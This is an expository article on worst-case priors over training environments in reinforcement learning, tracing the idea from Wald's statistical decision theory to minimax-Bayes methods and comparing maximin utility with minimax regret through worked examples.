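# Worst-case priors over training environments: when training against them gives good transfer, and how sets of subjective priors extend the idea

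## Why does the distribution over training environments matter for transfer?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. The designer rarely knows exactly which task the agent will face in use, so the usual approach is to train it on many tasks, mostly simulated, and hope that its behaviour carries over to the real one. The designer must then choose how often each task comes up in training, and it is easy to make this choice without noticing. One proposal, old in statistics and fairly new in reinforcement learning, is to train on the mixture of tasks that is worst for the agent. A later variant uses the worst mixture among only those the designer finds plausible.

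### Environments, policies and priors

An environment, written μ, is one fully specified task. Formally, it is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each state and action, and a horizon T, the number of steps in an episode. In the partially observable version, the agent sees only an incomplete signal of the state. An environment can also include other agents. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) treats each possible set of unfamiliar teammates as a separate environment, because teammates affect what an agent's actions lead to. For example, the same action by a surgical robot can have different results when the surgeon has different habits.

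A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action after each history of observations and actions. In a known and fully observed environment, the agent needs only the current state and the time left. When the agent does not know which environment it is in, its earlier observations are evidence about that, and a policy that uses them is called an adaptive policy. For example, an adaptive driving program might brake lightly at the start of a run and corner more slowly if the car slides.

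The utility U(π, μ) is the expected total reward of π in μ. A prior over environments, written β, is a probability distribution over them, and the utility of a policy under a prior is the weighted average

U(π, β) = Σ β(μ) U(π, μ),

where the sum runs over the environments. A policy that makes this average as high as possible is Bayes-optimal for β. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, point out two readings of β. It may be a subjective prior, which expresses the designer's own beliefs about which environments are likely, or it may describe how the world really draws environments. Training gives it another role again. A designer who samples training environments from β, and trains well, ends up with a policy close to Bayes-optimal for β, whether or not anybody believes in β.

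The regret of a policy π in environment μ is R(π, μ) = U*(μ) − U(π, μ), where U*(μ) is the best achievable utility in μ. Averaging regret over a prior β gives the Bayesian regret L(π, β). If the prior is fixed, maximising expected utility is equivalent to minimising Bayesian regret, because the average of U*(μ) does not depend on the policy. The two can differ when the prior is also chosen.

In *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, Jiang (2023) uses "transfer" to mean applying a policy to a distribution that differs from the one it was trained on. Zero-shot transfer is performance in new environments without further training. In tests by Villin and colleagues, for instance, trained policies played alongside teammates that were absent from training. An adaptive policy may still react to what it observes during the episode, but the rule by which it reacts stays the same.

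### Training on a mixture optimises for that mixture

Suppose an agent has only two policies available and must commit to one before it can tell which of two environments it is in. Policy A earns 10 in environment 1 and 0 in environment 2. Policy B earns 0 in environment 1 and 4 in environment 2.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Average under a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
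| Utility of B | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Regret of A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Regret of B | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Under the uniform prior, A has the higher expected return, 5 against 2, but it earns nothing in environment 2. A is the right policy for an equal mixture of the two environments, so this result is not a training bug and longer training would not remove it.

If the mixture changes after training so that environment 1 turns up only one time in ten, A averages 1 and B averages 3.6. Kleine Buening and colleagues illustrate the general case for two environments by plotting utility against the prior. Each fixed policy is a straight line, because its average utility is linear in the prior. The best achievable utility at each prior forms a convex curve along the top of these lines. The line for a policy that is Bayes-optimal for the training prior touches the curve at that prior and lies on or below it everywhere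 else. The training objective does not depend on how far below the curve the line falls at other priors. This is why Villin and colleagues hold that work with an arbitrarily chosen fixed prior offers limited robustness, since it ensures the highest utility only for that prior.

The distribution over training environments does not matter if one policy is optimal in every environment, perhaps because the agent can immediately tell which environment it is in and respond accordingly. That policy is then Bayes-optimal for every prior. The distribution matters when the environments call for different behaviour and the agent cannot tell them apart in time, or can do so only by giving up reward. In the example, an agent that knew the environment in advance would average 7 under the uniform prior (10 half the time, 4 the other half), while the best an agent without that knowledge can do is 5. The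 difference of 2 is A's Bayesian regret, the average reward lost by not knowing the environment.

The training distribution matters even when a single policy could work in every environment, because that policy must be found in a finite number of episodes. Jiang notes that random sampling may only rarely pick the environments most useful for learning.

So far, deployment has changed only the proportions of the training environments. It can also include an environment that was never in training. The weighted sum above has no term for such an environment, so it is much less useful here. A training mixture may still help by pushing the agent towards behaviour that works more widely, but showing this requires either an experiment or an extra assumption about how the new environment resembles the old ones.

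### What to do when the deployment distribution is unknown

The most common response is to give every training environment equal weight. Villin and colleagues write that teamwork researchers commonly construct representative scenarios and weight them equally. In robotics, randomly sampling simulated environments is called domain randomisation. Decision theorists call the underlying rule the Principle of Insufficient Reason. Under this rule, someone who has no reason to think one outcome more likely than another treats them all as equally likely.

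It can look as though a designer who does this has avoided choosing a prior. But a uniform prior is a prior like any other, and it depends on how the designer happens to have listed the possibilities. Jiang gives the example of an ice cream vendor who must order stock before knowing the weather:

| Order | Cold | Warm | Hot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $250 | $200 | $150 | $200 |
| Medium | $200 | $500 | $500 | $400 |
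| Large | $100 | $300 | $750 | $383 |

Equal weights favour the medium order. Suppose the vendor splits "hot" into "hot" and "very hot", with the same profits in each. Nothing about the ice cream business has changed, but equal weights over the four outcomes favour the large order, at $475 against $425. The two-environment example has the same problem. If we add two more copies of environment 2 that differ only in wall colour, the uniform average of A falls to 2.5 and that of B rises to 3. Generating environments from simulator parameters involves the same kind of choice, though it is harder to see, because equal weight on parameter settings need not mean equal weight on anything the designer cares about. Jiang's own objection is that the rule may give weight to outcomes that rarely or never occur, and that the distribution used in domain randomisation can reflect little more than the quirks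 of the program that generates the environments.

A designer can instead state a belief about how likely each environment is and train the policy that is Bayes-optimal for it. Someone who thinks environment 2 is nine times as likely as environment 1 chooses B and expects a utility of 3.6. If the belief is accurate, no other policy gives higher average utility. But Kleine Buening and colleagues observe that it is unclear how to select a prior from first principles when the designer has no domain knowledge and still wants to be robust. An environment with 5 states and 2 actions, the size they use in one of their experiments, has ten separate probability distributions over next states, or 40 free numbers. The prior must be a joint distribution over all 40, and few people have beliefs that detailed.

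The remaining response is to prepare for the worst prior. This can be described as a zero-sum game with simultaneous moves, in which the agent chooses a policy and an opponent, who can't see that policy, picks β to hurt the agent. If the opponent could see that the agent had chosen A, it would put all the weight on environment 2, and if it saw B, it would put all the weight on environment 1. Without that knowledge, the opponent needs a mixture that leaves the agent badly off whatever it does, while the agent needs a policy that does tolerably whichever β the opponent picks. The minimax theorem gives conditions under which this game has a definite value. The opponent's best choice is the worst-case prior, which statisticians call the least favourable prior.

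The maximin utility policy makes its lowest utility over the allowed priors as high as possible. This guarantees the designer at least that utility on any mixture the opponent was allowed to choose. The drawback is a lower average utility if the policy is deployed under easier conditions than the opponent would choose.

The best decision can also depend on how "worst" is measured. Among the vendor's three orders, the medium one has the highest guaranteed profit, $200. The large order has the lowest maximum regret, also $200, which is the most its profit can fall below that of the best order for the day's weather. Jiang considers the guaranteed-profit rule prone to excessive caution and uses regret instead.

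### From Wald to Markov decision processes

Worst-case priors come from 1940s statistics, above all from the work of Abraham Wald. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) gives the example of an inspector who must accept or reject a batch of goods with an unknown share of defects. The inspector can examine some units, look at the results, and examine more before deciding. Wald's decision function prescribes what to do after every possible run of results, so it is an adaptive policy. Its risk is the expected loss from a wrong decision plus the expected cost of the inspection. A prior distribution over the unknown facts is least favourable if it makes the lowest achievable average risk as high as possible. Wald showed that, under weak restrictions, a decision function that minimises the maximum risk is also a Bayes solution for a least favourable distribution, meaning that it minimises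 average risk under that distribution. Preparing for the worst case therefore also means optimising for a particular prior, though this prior comes from the structure of the problem, while a Bayesian would take it from somebody's opinion.

Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, dates the minimax rule in Wald's work to 1939 and the idea of a game against Nature to 1945. Wald used priors as mathematical tools but rejected Bayesianism as a philosophy. He acknowledged that we can hardly say Nature wants to maximise the risk, but suggested that it is "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it does, since the experimenter does not know Nature's choice.

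Regret in its modern form owes more to Leonard Savage, who reviewed Wald's book in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). As Giocoli recounts, Savage defined the loss of an act in a given state of the world as the most that any act could have earned there minus what this act earned. He also gave an unusual defence of minimax, arguing that a group that must act together may well need it because its members' beliefs differ and nobody's have priority. A single person does not need it, he argued, because she always has some beliefs about the state of the world. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, later listed minimax rules among "ill-founded" devices, in a preface written seventeen years after the first edition. His point about the single person also applies to training environments, because a designer who knows something about deployment discards that knowledge by preparing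 for the worst of all conceivable priors. One way to keep it is to restrict the opponent to an ambiguity set, a set of priors that the designer finds plausible.

Decisions made in stages entered the theory early, partly because of the war. In 1943 a US Navy captain complained that tests of naval shells continued for thousands of rounds after any seasoned expert could have seen the answer, and Wald responded with a test in which the statistician decides after each observation whether to stop. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, treated the general case, in which the statistician either stops and acts or pays to keep sampling at each stage. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, counts the 1949 paper among Blackwell's three cornerstones. The 1949 paper includes a section on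 the theory of games alongside its Bayes solutions, but Kleine Buening and colleagues judge that it did not combine the minimax and Bayesian approaches. They take the combination, which they call minimax-Bayes, from James Berger's 1985 textbook *Statistical Decision Theory and Bayesian Analysis*.

In sampling problems of this kind, the statistician's choices affect what he learns and the losses he incurs, but not the unknown facts. In a Markov decision process, actions also move the agent from state to state, so a poor early choice can rule out later rewards as well as later information. Androulakis and Dimitrakakis (2014), in *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret*, brought worst-case priors to this setting. They started from the common complaint that Bayesian methods leave open how to specify prior beliefs, and they already considered an opponent restricted to priors under which the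 average of some chosen statistic matches its observed value. For computation they adapted the weighted majority algorithm, which keeps a weight on every candidate policy and raises the weights of those that do well against the opponent's latest prior. This seemed workable when there were few policies and environments, but they wrote that there did not appear to be a useful procedure for larger problems.

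## What is a worst-case prior, and when does one exist?

The simultaneous game that defines the worst-case prior has two versions. In the utility version, the agent picks a policy π to raise U(π, β), and the opponent picks a prior β from an allowed set B to lower it. In the regret version, the agent picks π to lower the Bayesian regret L(π, β), and the opponent picks β to raise it. Kleine Buening and colleagues set up both versions for Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions, a reward function the agent knows, and a fixed horizon T.

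The easiest way into a simultaneous game is to ask what would happen if one player had to move first. An agent that moves first, and whose policy the opponent can see, can secure max_π min_β U(π, β). If the opponent moves first instead, it can hold the agent to min_β max_π U(π, β). Seeing the other player's move never hurts, so

max_π min_β U(π, β) ≤ min_β max_π U(π, β).

When the two sides are equal, the order of play makes no difference, and their shared value is called the value of the game. The worst-case prior, written β*, attains the minimum on the right, and the maximin utility policy attains the maximum on the left. In the regret game, β* is the prior that maximizes the lowest achievable Bayesian regret.

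### Solving the two-environment example

In the earlier example, policy A earns 10 in environment 1 and 0 in environment 2, while policy B earns 0 and 4. Let p be the prior probability of environment 1. Then A averages 10p and B averages 4(1 − p), and an agent that knows p chooses the policy with the larger average. The opponent chooses p to make that larger average as small as possible, which happens when the two averages are equal. Setting 10p = 4(1 − p) gives p = 2/7, and both policies then average 20/7, about 2.86. The worst-case prior therefore puts 2/7 on environment 1 and 5/7 on environment 2.

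If the agent moves first, neither A nor B alone guarantees it more than 0. But an agent that plays A with probability q earns, on average, 10q in environment 1 and 4(1 − q) in environment 2. These are equal at q = 2/7, where the agent averages 20/7 in both. The value of the game is therefore 20/7, because the agent can guarantee that much and the opponent can hold it to that much.

The agent has to randomise to get this. If the rules allowed only A or B, the agent could guarantee itself only 0, but an opponent moving first could not hold it below 20/7. Because these numbers differ, the game would have no value. Kleine Buening and colleagues conjecture that games restricted to deterministic policies generally have no value.

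The worst-case prior depends on the policies' payoffs and does not estimate how often each environment occurs. If B earned 8 in environment 2 instead of 4, the weight on environment 1 would rise from 2/7 to 4/9, even if the environments occurred just as often as before. Duplicate environments do not change the worst-case value. Under uniform weights, adding two copies of environment 2 with different wall colours reversed the choice of policy. Here the opponent can split its 5/7 among the copies in any way and the value stays at 20/7, so one problem can have many worst-case priors. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, state that for statistical decisions in general, a least favourable prior need not be unique and depends on the optimality criterion and the class of rules available.

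### Why a finite game always has a value

Suppose there are finitely many environments, states and actions, and the horizon is fixed. A deterministic policy d assigns one action to each possible history. There are finitely many histories, so there are finitely many deterministic policies. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) bounds this number for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. With two actions, five possible observations and five rounds, the bound is 2^3125, which has 941 digits. The argument below only needs the number to be finite.

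Following a stochastic policy π is equivalent to choosing a deterministic policy at random and following it. Before the episode starts, the agent could draw an action for every possible history h from π(a | h), then follow the resulting list. No history occurs twice in an episode, so drawing the actions in advance doesn't change the probability of any course the episode could take.

The reverse also holds. Suppose the agent draws a deterministic policy from a lottery σ and follows it. The probability of a history h is then a product of two factors: the total weight σ gives to policies that choose the actions in h, and the probability that the environment produces the states in h after those actions. To imitate the lottery, a stochastic policy should choose action a after h with probability

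π(a | h) = σ(policies that choose the actions in h, then a) / σ(policies that choose the actions in h).

The environment's factor cancels, so a single stochastic policy reproduces the lottery in every environment. This is a version of a 1953 theorem by the game theorist Harold Kuhn, and it requires the agent to remember its history. For example, a memoryless policy that flips a coin at each step can't reproduce a single coin flip between "always left" and "always right".

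We can therefore replace π by σ and write the utility as

U(σ, β) = Σ_μ Σ_d β(μ) σ(d) U(d, μ).

This is bilinear, meaning it is linear in σ for fixed β and linear in β for fixed σ. The Bayesian regret has the same form, with R(d, μ) in place of U(d, μ). Kleine Buening and colleagues apply von Neumann's minimax theorem, which guarantees that every finite game of this kind has a value.

The theorem has a fairly short proof, which also shows where the worst-case prior comes from. With n environments, we represent each policy by a point in n-dimensional space whose coordinates are its utilities in those environments. Because the agent can randomise, the achievable points form a convex set G. Let v be the highest utility the agent can guarantee in every environment. The points whose coordinates all exceed v form a second convex set, Q, which doesn't overlap with G because the agent can't guarantee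 more than v.

Because G and Q are convex and don't overlap, a flat surface separates them. That is, there are weights w₁, …, wₙ, not all zero, such that Σ wᵢgᵢ ≤ Σ wᵢxᵢ for every g in G and every x in Q. None of the weights is negative, because the coordinates of x can grow without limit and a negative weight would eventually make the right-hand side smaller than the left. We can therefore rescale the weights to add up to 1, which makes them a prior, β*. Letting x approach (v, …, v) gives U(π, β*) ≤ v for every policy π. So an opponent that moves first can choose β* and hold the agent to v, the same value the agent can guarantee by moving first.

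In the two-environment example, G is the line segment from (10, 0) to (0, 4), and the weights (2/7, 5/7) are perpendicular to it.

This also works when the opponent is restricted to any closed convex set of priors over the finite list of environments, by Maurice Sion's more general minimax theorem of 1958. The restricted set that Androulakis and Dimitrakakis proposed is closed and convex because fixing the average of a statistic is a linear equation in β.

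### An opponent that sees the policy can pick one environment

If the opponent knows the policy, it has no need to mix. For a fixed π, the Bayesian regret L(π, β) is a weighted average of the regrets R(π, μ), and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. The opponent reaches that largest number by putting all its weight on the environment where π has the highest regret. Hence

max_β L(π, β) = max_μ R(π, μ).

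By the same reasoning, a prior that gives π its lowest utility can put all its weight on a single environment. A designer can therefore find the utility that a policy guarantees over all mixtures of the training environments by testing it in each environment separately.

The equation holds only if B includes the priors that put all their weight on one environment. Suppose the designer is sure that environment 1 has a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. A's worst allowed prior is 0.4, where it averages 4. No policy does better than 4 at that prior, so A is now the maximin utility policy, and the guarantee rises from 20/7 to 4. But A can still earn 0 in environment 2, so testing the environments one by one would greatly understate what A guarantees under the allowed priors.

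### Regret against an oracle that knows only the prior

So far, regret has meant the shortfall against an oracle that knows the environment. Kleine Buening and colleagues also define the shortfall against an oracle that knows only β, and call it the Bayes-optimal regret:

R(π, β) = U*(β) − U(π, β),

where U*(β) is the highest average utility that any policy can achieve under β. The two are related by

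L(π, β) = L(π*(β), β) + R(π, β),

where π*(β) is a Bayes-optimal policy for β. For example, B has a Bayesian regret of 5 under the uniform prior. Of this, 2 is the cost of not knowing the environment, which even the best policy pays. The other 3 is the cost of choosing B when A is better on average.

The Bayes-optimal regret is a good measure of the damage from training on the wrong prior. For instance, when environment 1 occurs only one time in ten, training on the uniform prior gives a regret of 2.6, the gap between B's average and A's. If this regret is used as the game's objective, however, the game has no value whenever two of the environments have no optimal policy in common. The objective might still seem fairer, since it doesn't penalize the agent for ignorance that no policy could avoid.

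If the opponent moves first, the agent can answer any β with a Bayes-optimal policy for β, so its Bayes-optimal regret is exactly 0. If the agent moves first, the opponent can respond with a prior that puts all its weight on one environment μ. An oracle that knows this prior also knows the environment, so R(π, β) is the ordinary regret R(π, μ). The opponent can't do better than choosing the worst such environment, because R(π, β) ≤ L(π, β) ≤ max_μ R(π, μ). (Kleine Buening and colleagues adapted this step from a proof for bandits by Tor Lattimore.) If two environments share no optimal policy, every policy has positive regret in at least one of them. In the example, playing A with probability q gives regret 10(1 − q) in environment 1 and 4q in environment 2, and these are never both zero. The agent therefore does strictly worse by moving first.

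The earlier proof fails here because U*(β) is convex in β rather than linear. When the opponent mixes environments to confuse the agent, it also confuses the oracle. If the agent is free to respond, every prior is equally harmless, so there is no unique worst-case prior.

### Why training on the worst-case prior is not enough

It is natural to think that a designer who has found β* can simply train the best policy for it. The example shows what can go wrong:

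| Policy | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Average under β* | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 20/7 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 20/7 | 0 |
| A with probability 2/7, otherwise B | 20/7 | 20/7 | 20/7 | 20/7 |

All three policies are Bayes-optimal for the worst-case prior, as is every other mixture of A and B, but only the one in the last row is robust. A designer could compute β* exactly, train a policy that is optimal for it, and still end up with pure A, which earns nothing in environment 2.

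I expect this to be common, because every prior has a deterministic policy among its best responses, and the training objective doesn't favor the right mixture. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the Bayes-optimal policy's Bayesian regret at the worst-case prior equals the value of the game, but they also warn that this policy need not be a minimax policy. They found the same pattern as in the table in a task with two randomly generated environments and five steps. Two policies were best responses to the worst-case prior. One did better for priors on one side of it, and the other did better for priors on the other side. The minimax regret policy had the same regret under every prior.

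That flatness follows from the definitions. A maximin utility policy earns at least v in every environment and exactly v on average under β*, so it must earn exactly v in every environment to which β* gives positive weight. If a trained policy's utility differs between two such environments, it is not the maximin policy.

The maximin policy is always a best response to β*, so if β* has only one best response, that response is the maximin policy and is therefore safe. *Quantum Minimax Theorem* (2014) includes this result as a corollary for quantum measurements, and the same logic applies here. However, with finitely many environments and a fixed horizon, the curve of best achievable utilities consists of flat pieces, and its lowest point is often a corner where several policies tie.

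A best response can also be fragile when β* gives no weight to some environment, because that environment may produce observations that are impossible under β*. Training on β* alone doesn't constrain what the policy does after such observations, because that behaviour has no effect on the policy's average under β*. Lim and Park prove that a minimax rule remains optimal after the data arrive if we update the least favourable prior by Bayes' rule. But their result can fail on a set of data with probability zero under that prior, so it doesn't guarantee optimality after these observations.

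### Infinitely many environments

Simulators usually have continuous settings, such as friction or mass, so the set of possible environments is infinite and a value may not exist. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2022), in *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis*, give a standard counterexample, which is equivalent to a game in which each player names a whole number and the larger number wins. Whether the agent or its opponent commits first to a lottery over numbers, the other can then name a number large enough to win almost certainly.

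The trouble is that the numbers grow without limit. This can't happen if the set of environments is compact, which roughly means that any sequence of environments in the set has a subsequence that converges to an environment in the set. Duanmu and colleagues prove that a value and a worst-case prior both exist if the set is compact, each rule's risk is upper semicontinuous, and some rule has bounded risk. Upper semicontinuity means that the risk at a limit is at least as high as the risks leading up to it. Without it, the game can have a value but no worst-case prior. *Quantum Minimax Theorem* gives an example in which the loss doesn't depend on the decision and gets arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it. The value is 1, but for every prior there is a slightly worse one.

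Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality*, extended the argument to Markov decision processes. They assume that the set of environment parameters is compact and that each policy's regret is bounded and continuous in the parameters. Under these assumptions, the minimax regret equals the highest Bayesian regret that an opponent can force by moving first and choosing any prior over this set. The sets of states and actions can be infinite.

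These assumptions hold in the setting of Kleine Buening and colleagues, even when every possible transition function is allowed. With finitely many states and actions, an environment is a finite list of probabilities, and the set of these lists is compact. The utility of a fixed policy is a sum over finitely many histories, each weighted by a product of transition and action probabilities, so it is continuous. The best achievable utility is the largest of finitely many such sums, so both it and the regret are continuous. A worst-case prior also exists, because the lowest achievable Bayesian regret is a continuous function on a compact set of priors and therefore reaches its maximum.

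Minimax regret can also equal the worst Bayesian regret when the agent's set of strategies is compact, even if the opponent's set of priors is not. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2019) studies games in which the agent sees only a signal related to its loss. It assumes that the set of actions is finite but allows any set of outcomes or signals. Lotteries over deterministic policies then form a compact set, and Sion's theorem gives equality between the minimax regret and the worst Bayesian regret over priors supported on finitely many outcome sequences. There may be no prior that attains this worst case, only priors that approach it, because the set of priors need not be compact. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) obtains a similar equality for any class of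 environments with finitely many decisions, bounded rewards and countably many possible outcomes.

A worst-case (least favourable) prior can be simple even when the set of environments is infinite. *Selecting the Best Arm in One-Shot Multi-Arm RCTs* (2025) studies a trial that compares J treatments and ends with the choice of one. The treatment effects can take infinitely many values, but some worst-case prior for regret puts weight on at most J of them. Symmetry can narrow the search further. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) studies whether to adopt a programme of unknown benefit or collect more data first. Wald's 1950 theorems guarantee that a worst-case prior exists in this problem. Averaging it with its mirror image around zero gives a prior that is at least as bad, so we need only search among symmetric priors. A worst-case prior can't put all its weight on zero benefit,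 because then neither choice would cause regret.

### Dirichlet priors

Kleine Buening and colleagues left open whether the game has a value when the opponent must choose from an infinite family of priors, such as the Dirichlet products. A Dirichlet-product prior gives each state and action its own independent Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities, here the next-state probabilities. The theorem of Bongole and colleagues doesn't answer this question, because it applies when the opponent can choose any prior.

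A small example shows that the answer is no in general for Bayesian regret. Suppose the agent chooses once between two actions. The first leads to a good state with probability p₁ and the second with probability p₂. The good state gives a reward of 1, and any other outcome gives 0.

- **The agent moves first.** Say it picks the first action with probability q. By choosing large parameters, the opponent can concentrate a Dirichlet product as tightly as it likes around any environment. Near p₁ = 0 and p₂ = 1, the agent's regret is about q. Near p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0, it is about 1 − q. The agent's best choice is q = 1/2, and the opponent can then push its regret as close to 1/2 as it likes.
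- **The opponent moves first.** Under a Dirichlet product, p₁ and p₂ are independent. Call their means m₁ and m₂, with m₁ the larger. For given means, the average of max(p₁, p₂) is highest when each probability is either 0 or 1, and is then m₁ + m₂ − m₁m₂. The agent takes the first action and earns m₁, so its Bayesian regret is at most m₂(1 − m₁), which is never more than 1/4.

Since 1/4 is less than 1/2, this game has no value. An unrestricted opponent could force a regret of 1/2 by putting half its weight on each of the two extreme environments, so that exactly one action works and the agent can't tell which. No Dirichlet product can express this prior, because it treats the two actions as unrelated.

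The gap closes if the opponent may secretly draw one of several Dirichlet products. Mixtures of tightly concentrated Dirichlet products can approximate any prior, so for finite states, actions and horizon the value is the same as in the unrestricted game. The original family leaves a gap because it isn't convex: the average of two Dirichlet products is usually not a Dirichlet product. It also isn't closed, since a prior on a single environment is a limit of Dirichlet products but not one itself. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) shows that if the set of priors isn't closed, the robust decision need not be Bayes-optimal for any prior in the set, though under the paper's conditions it is Bayes-optimal for some prior in the closure.

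So a search over Dirichlet products can return a prior that is milder than the true worst case. Kleine Buening and colleagues used this search for their larger tasks, and they say the policies it finds are not guaranteed to be globally robust.

*Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, 2026) shows how large the worst-case Bayesian regret is, without identifying the worst-case prior. It analyses posterior sampling, which draws one environment from the current posterior before each episode and acts optimally for it. With S states, A actions and K episodes of H steps each, the algorithm's Bayesian regret for large K is at most of order √(SAH³K), up to logarithmic factors, under every prior, including priors that correlate different actions, as in the example above. A known family of hard environments, treated as a prior, gives a lower bound of the same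 order. However, the algorithm has to know the prior, and the upper bound limits only its average regret under that prior, not its regret in each environment.

Long horizons can make best responses less fragile. *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (2026) gives conditions under which a Bayes-optimal agent's regret per period shrinks to zero as the agent becomes more patient, whatever the true environment. The prior must be close to a Dirichlet product or a finite mixture of them, meaning that the ratio of its density to theirs stays between positive bounds. Such a prior leaves the agent open to every possibility, and a patient agent has time to learn which is true. A prior concentrated on a few environments, like the least favourable ones for the J treatments, doesn't meet this condition.

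## Should the worst case be measured by utility or by regret?

The utility game and the regret game can lead to different policies. In the two-environment example, the maximin utility policy plays A with probability 2/7, while the minimax regret policy plays it with probability 5/7.

| Policy | Utility in 1 | Utility in 2 | Regret in 1 | Regret in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin utility (A with probability 2/7) | 20/7 | 20/7 | 50/7 | 8/7 |
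| Minimax regret (A with probability 5/7) | 50/7 | 8/7 | 20/7 | 20/7 |

The worst-case prior is the same in both games because the opponent's best choice in each is to make A and B equally good on average. Only the agent's mixture differs. In the utility game it evens out what the agent earns, and in the regret game it evens out how far the agent falls short of the best it could have earned.

### Environments where no policy earns anything

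Suppose we add a third environment, such as a maze with its exit walled off, in which A and B both earn 0. In the utility game, the opponent puts all its weight there, and the value falls from 20/7 to 0. Every policy earns 0 in the new environment and at least 0 in the others, so every policy is a maximin utility policy, including pure A and pure B. A designer who used this worst-case prior would train the agent only in the walled-off maze, where it has nothing to learn.

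In the regret game, the best achievable utility in the maze is also 0, so every policy has zero regret there and the opponent gains nothing by choosing it. The solution is still to choose A with probability 5/7 and B with probability 2/7, which gives regret 20/7 in each of the first two environments.

Kleine Buening and colleagues focus on regret for this reason. They point out that if nature can choose any prior, it can choose one under which all rewards are zero. This can easily happen in practice. In one of their test tasks, the agent starts in the first state and earns a reward only for taking a particular action in the last state. If the designer allows every possible transition function, there are some environments where the agent can never reach the last state.

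A milder version of the problem arises when the environment adds or subtracts a fixed amount whatever the agent does. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give the example of a planner deciding how much electricity generation to build in Britain. In some futures the country also has to pay for hydrogen infrastructure. That cost doesn't depend on the planner's decision, so it cancels out when calculating regret. But under the worst-case cost rule, it could determine which future is the worst one, and so which decision the rule recommends.

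Regret corrects for differences between environments in the level of rewards, but not in their scale. If we multiply all rewards in environment 1 by ten, the minimax regret policy plays A with probability 0.96 instead of 0.71. A designer who uses regret still has to decide whether a point of reward in one environment is worth as much as a point in another.

### Does it help to exclude hopeless environments?

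The designer could keep utility and remove the environments that cause the trouble. Villin and colleagues do this for teamwork, where each environment is a scenario with particular teammates. They call a population of teammates non-degenerative if, in every scenario it produces, some two policies have different utilities. The worse of the two falls short of the best achievable utility, so every scenario has some policy with positive regret. They consider the condition realistic for cooperative tasks, as long as teammates can't completely cancel out what the agent does.

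The condition excludes the walled-off maze, but it allows the difference between policies to be arbitrarily small. Suppose that in the third environment A earns 0 and B earns 0.1, so the condition holds. The maximin utility policy then plays B about 99% of the time and guarantees about 0.1. If instead A earns 0.1 and B earns 0, the maximin utility policy plays A about 98% of the time. A difference of 0.1 points in the third environment therefore almost entirely determines how the agent acts in the other two, where up to 10 points are at stake. The minimax regret policy plays A with probability 5/7 in both cases.

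The condition also allows environments that are very hard to learn. For example, an environment might give a reward of 1 for an exact sequence of ten left-or-right moves and 0 for anything else. Policies clearly differ there, but an agent that moves at random finds the reward only about once in 1,024 episodes. Until it does, an opponent that minimises utility has an incentive to keep choosing this environment. Using regret helps here only because the reward is small. The agent's regret in this environment is at most 1, less than the 20/7 that the opponent can already force. If the reward were 100, an opponent that maximises regret would concentrate on this environment too.

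Villin and colleagues found a related problem in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each of three rounds, two players simultaneously cooperate or defect. They earn 4 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. Against a partner that always defects, the agent can earn at most 3 in total, and it earns less if it ever cooperates, so the scenario is not degenerate. The worst-case prior for utility concentrated on this partner, and the trained policy never learned what to do when a partner cooperated.

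The objective allows this because any policy that defects until its partner first cooperates is guaranteed at least 3 points, whatever it does afterwards, since it earns 5 in the round when the partner cooperates. The guarantee therefore doesn't constrain how the agent treats a cooperative partner. The trained policy's highest regret was 9, the difference between the 12 points that two copies of a cooperative policy would each earn and the 3 that two defecting copies each earn. Villin and colleagues suggest that another policy could have the same worst-case utility and do better elsewhere.

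### When maximin utility ignores the evidence

Statisticians have a different objection to maximin utility. It concerns learning from observations, so it matters for adaptive policies. Suppose a safe action gives a utility of 0 in every environment, while a risky action gives 1 in a good environment and −1 in a bad one. Before acting, the agent sees a signal that correctly identifies the environment 80% of the time.

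| Policy | Utility, good | Utility, bad | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Follow the signal | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Always risky | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The maximin utility policy always plays safe, because any policy that sometimes takes the risk will sometimes take it in the bad environment and have negative utility there. This is true even if the signal is right 99.99% of the time. The minimax regret policy follows the signal, and its highest regret falls as the signal improves. Both environments satisfy the non-degeneracy condition, so that condition does not prevent the problem with maximin utility.

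Leonard Savage called the maximin rule "ultrapessimistic" on these grounds in 1951. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, applies the same criticism to choosing a medical treatment after a randomised trial. In common settings, the minimax regret rule is close to choosing the treatment with the better average result in the trial, while the maximin choice does not depend on the trial data. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) finds that when even unlimited data would not settle which treatment is better, maximin also typically keeps the existing policy regardless of the data.

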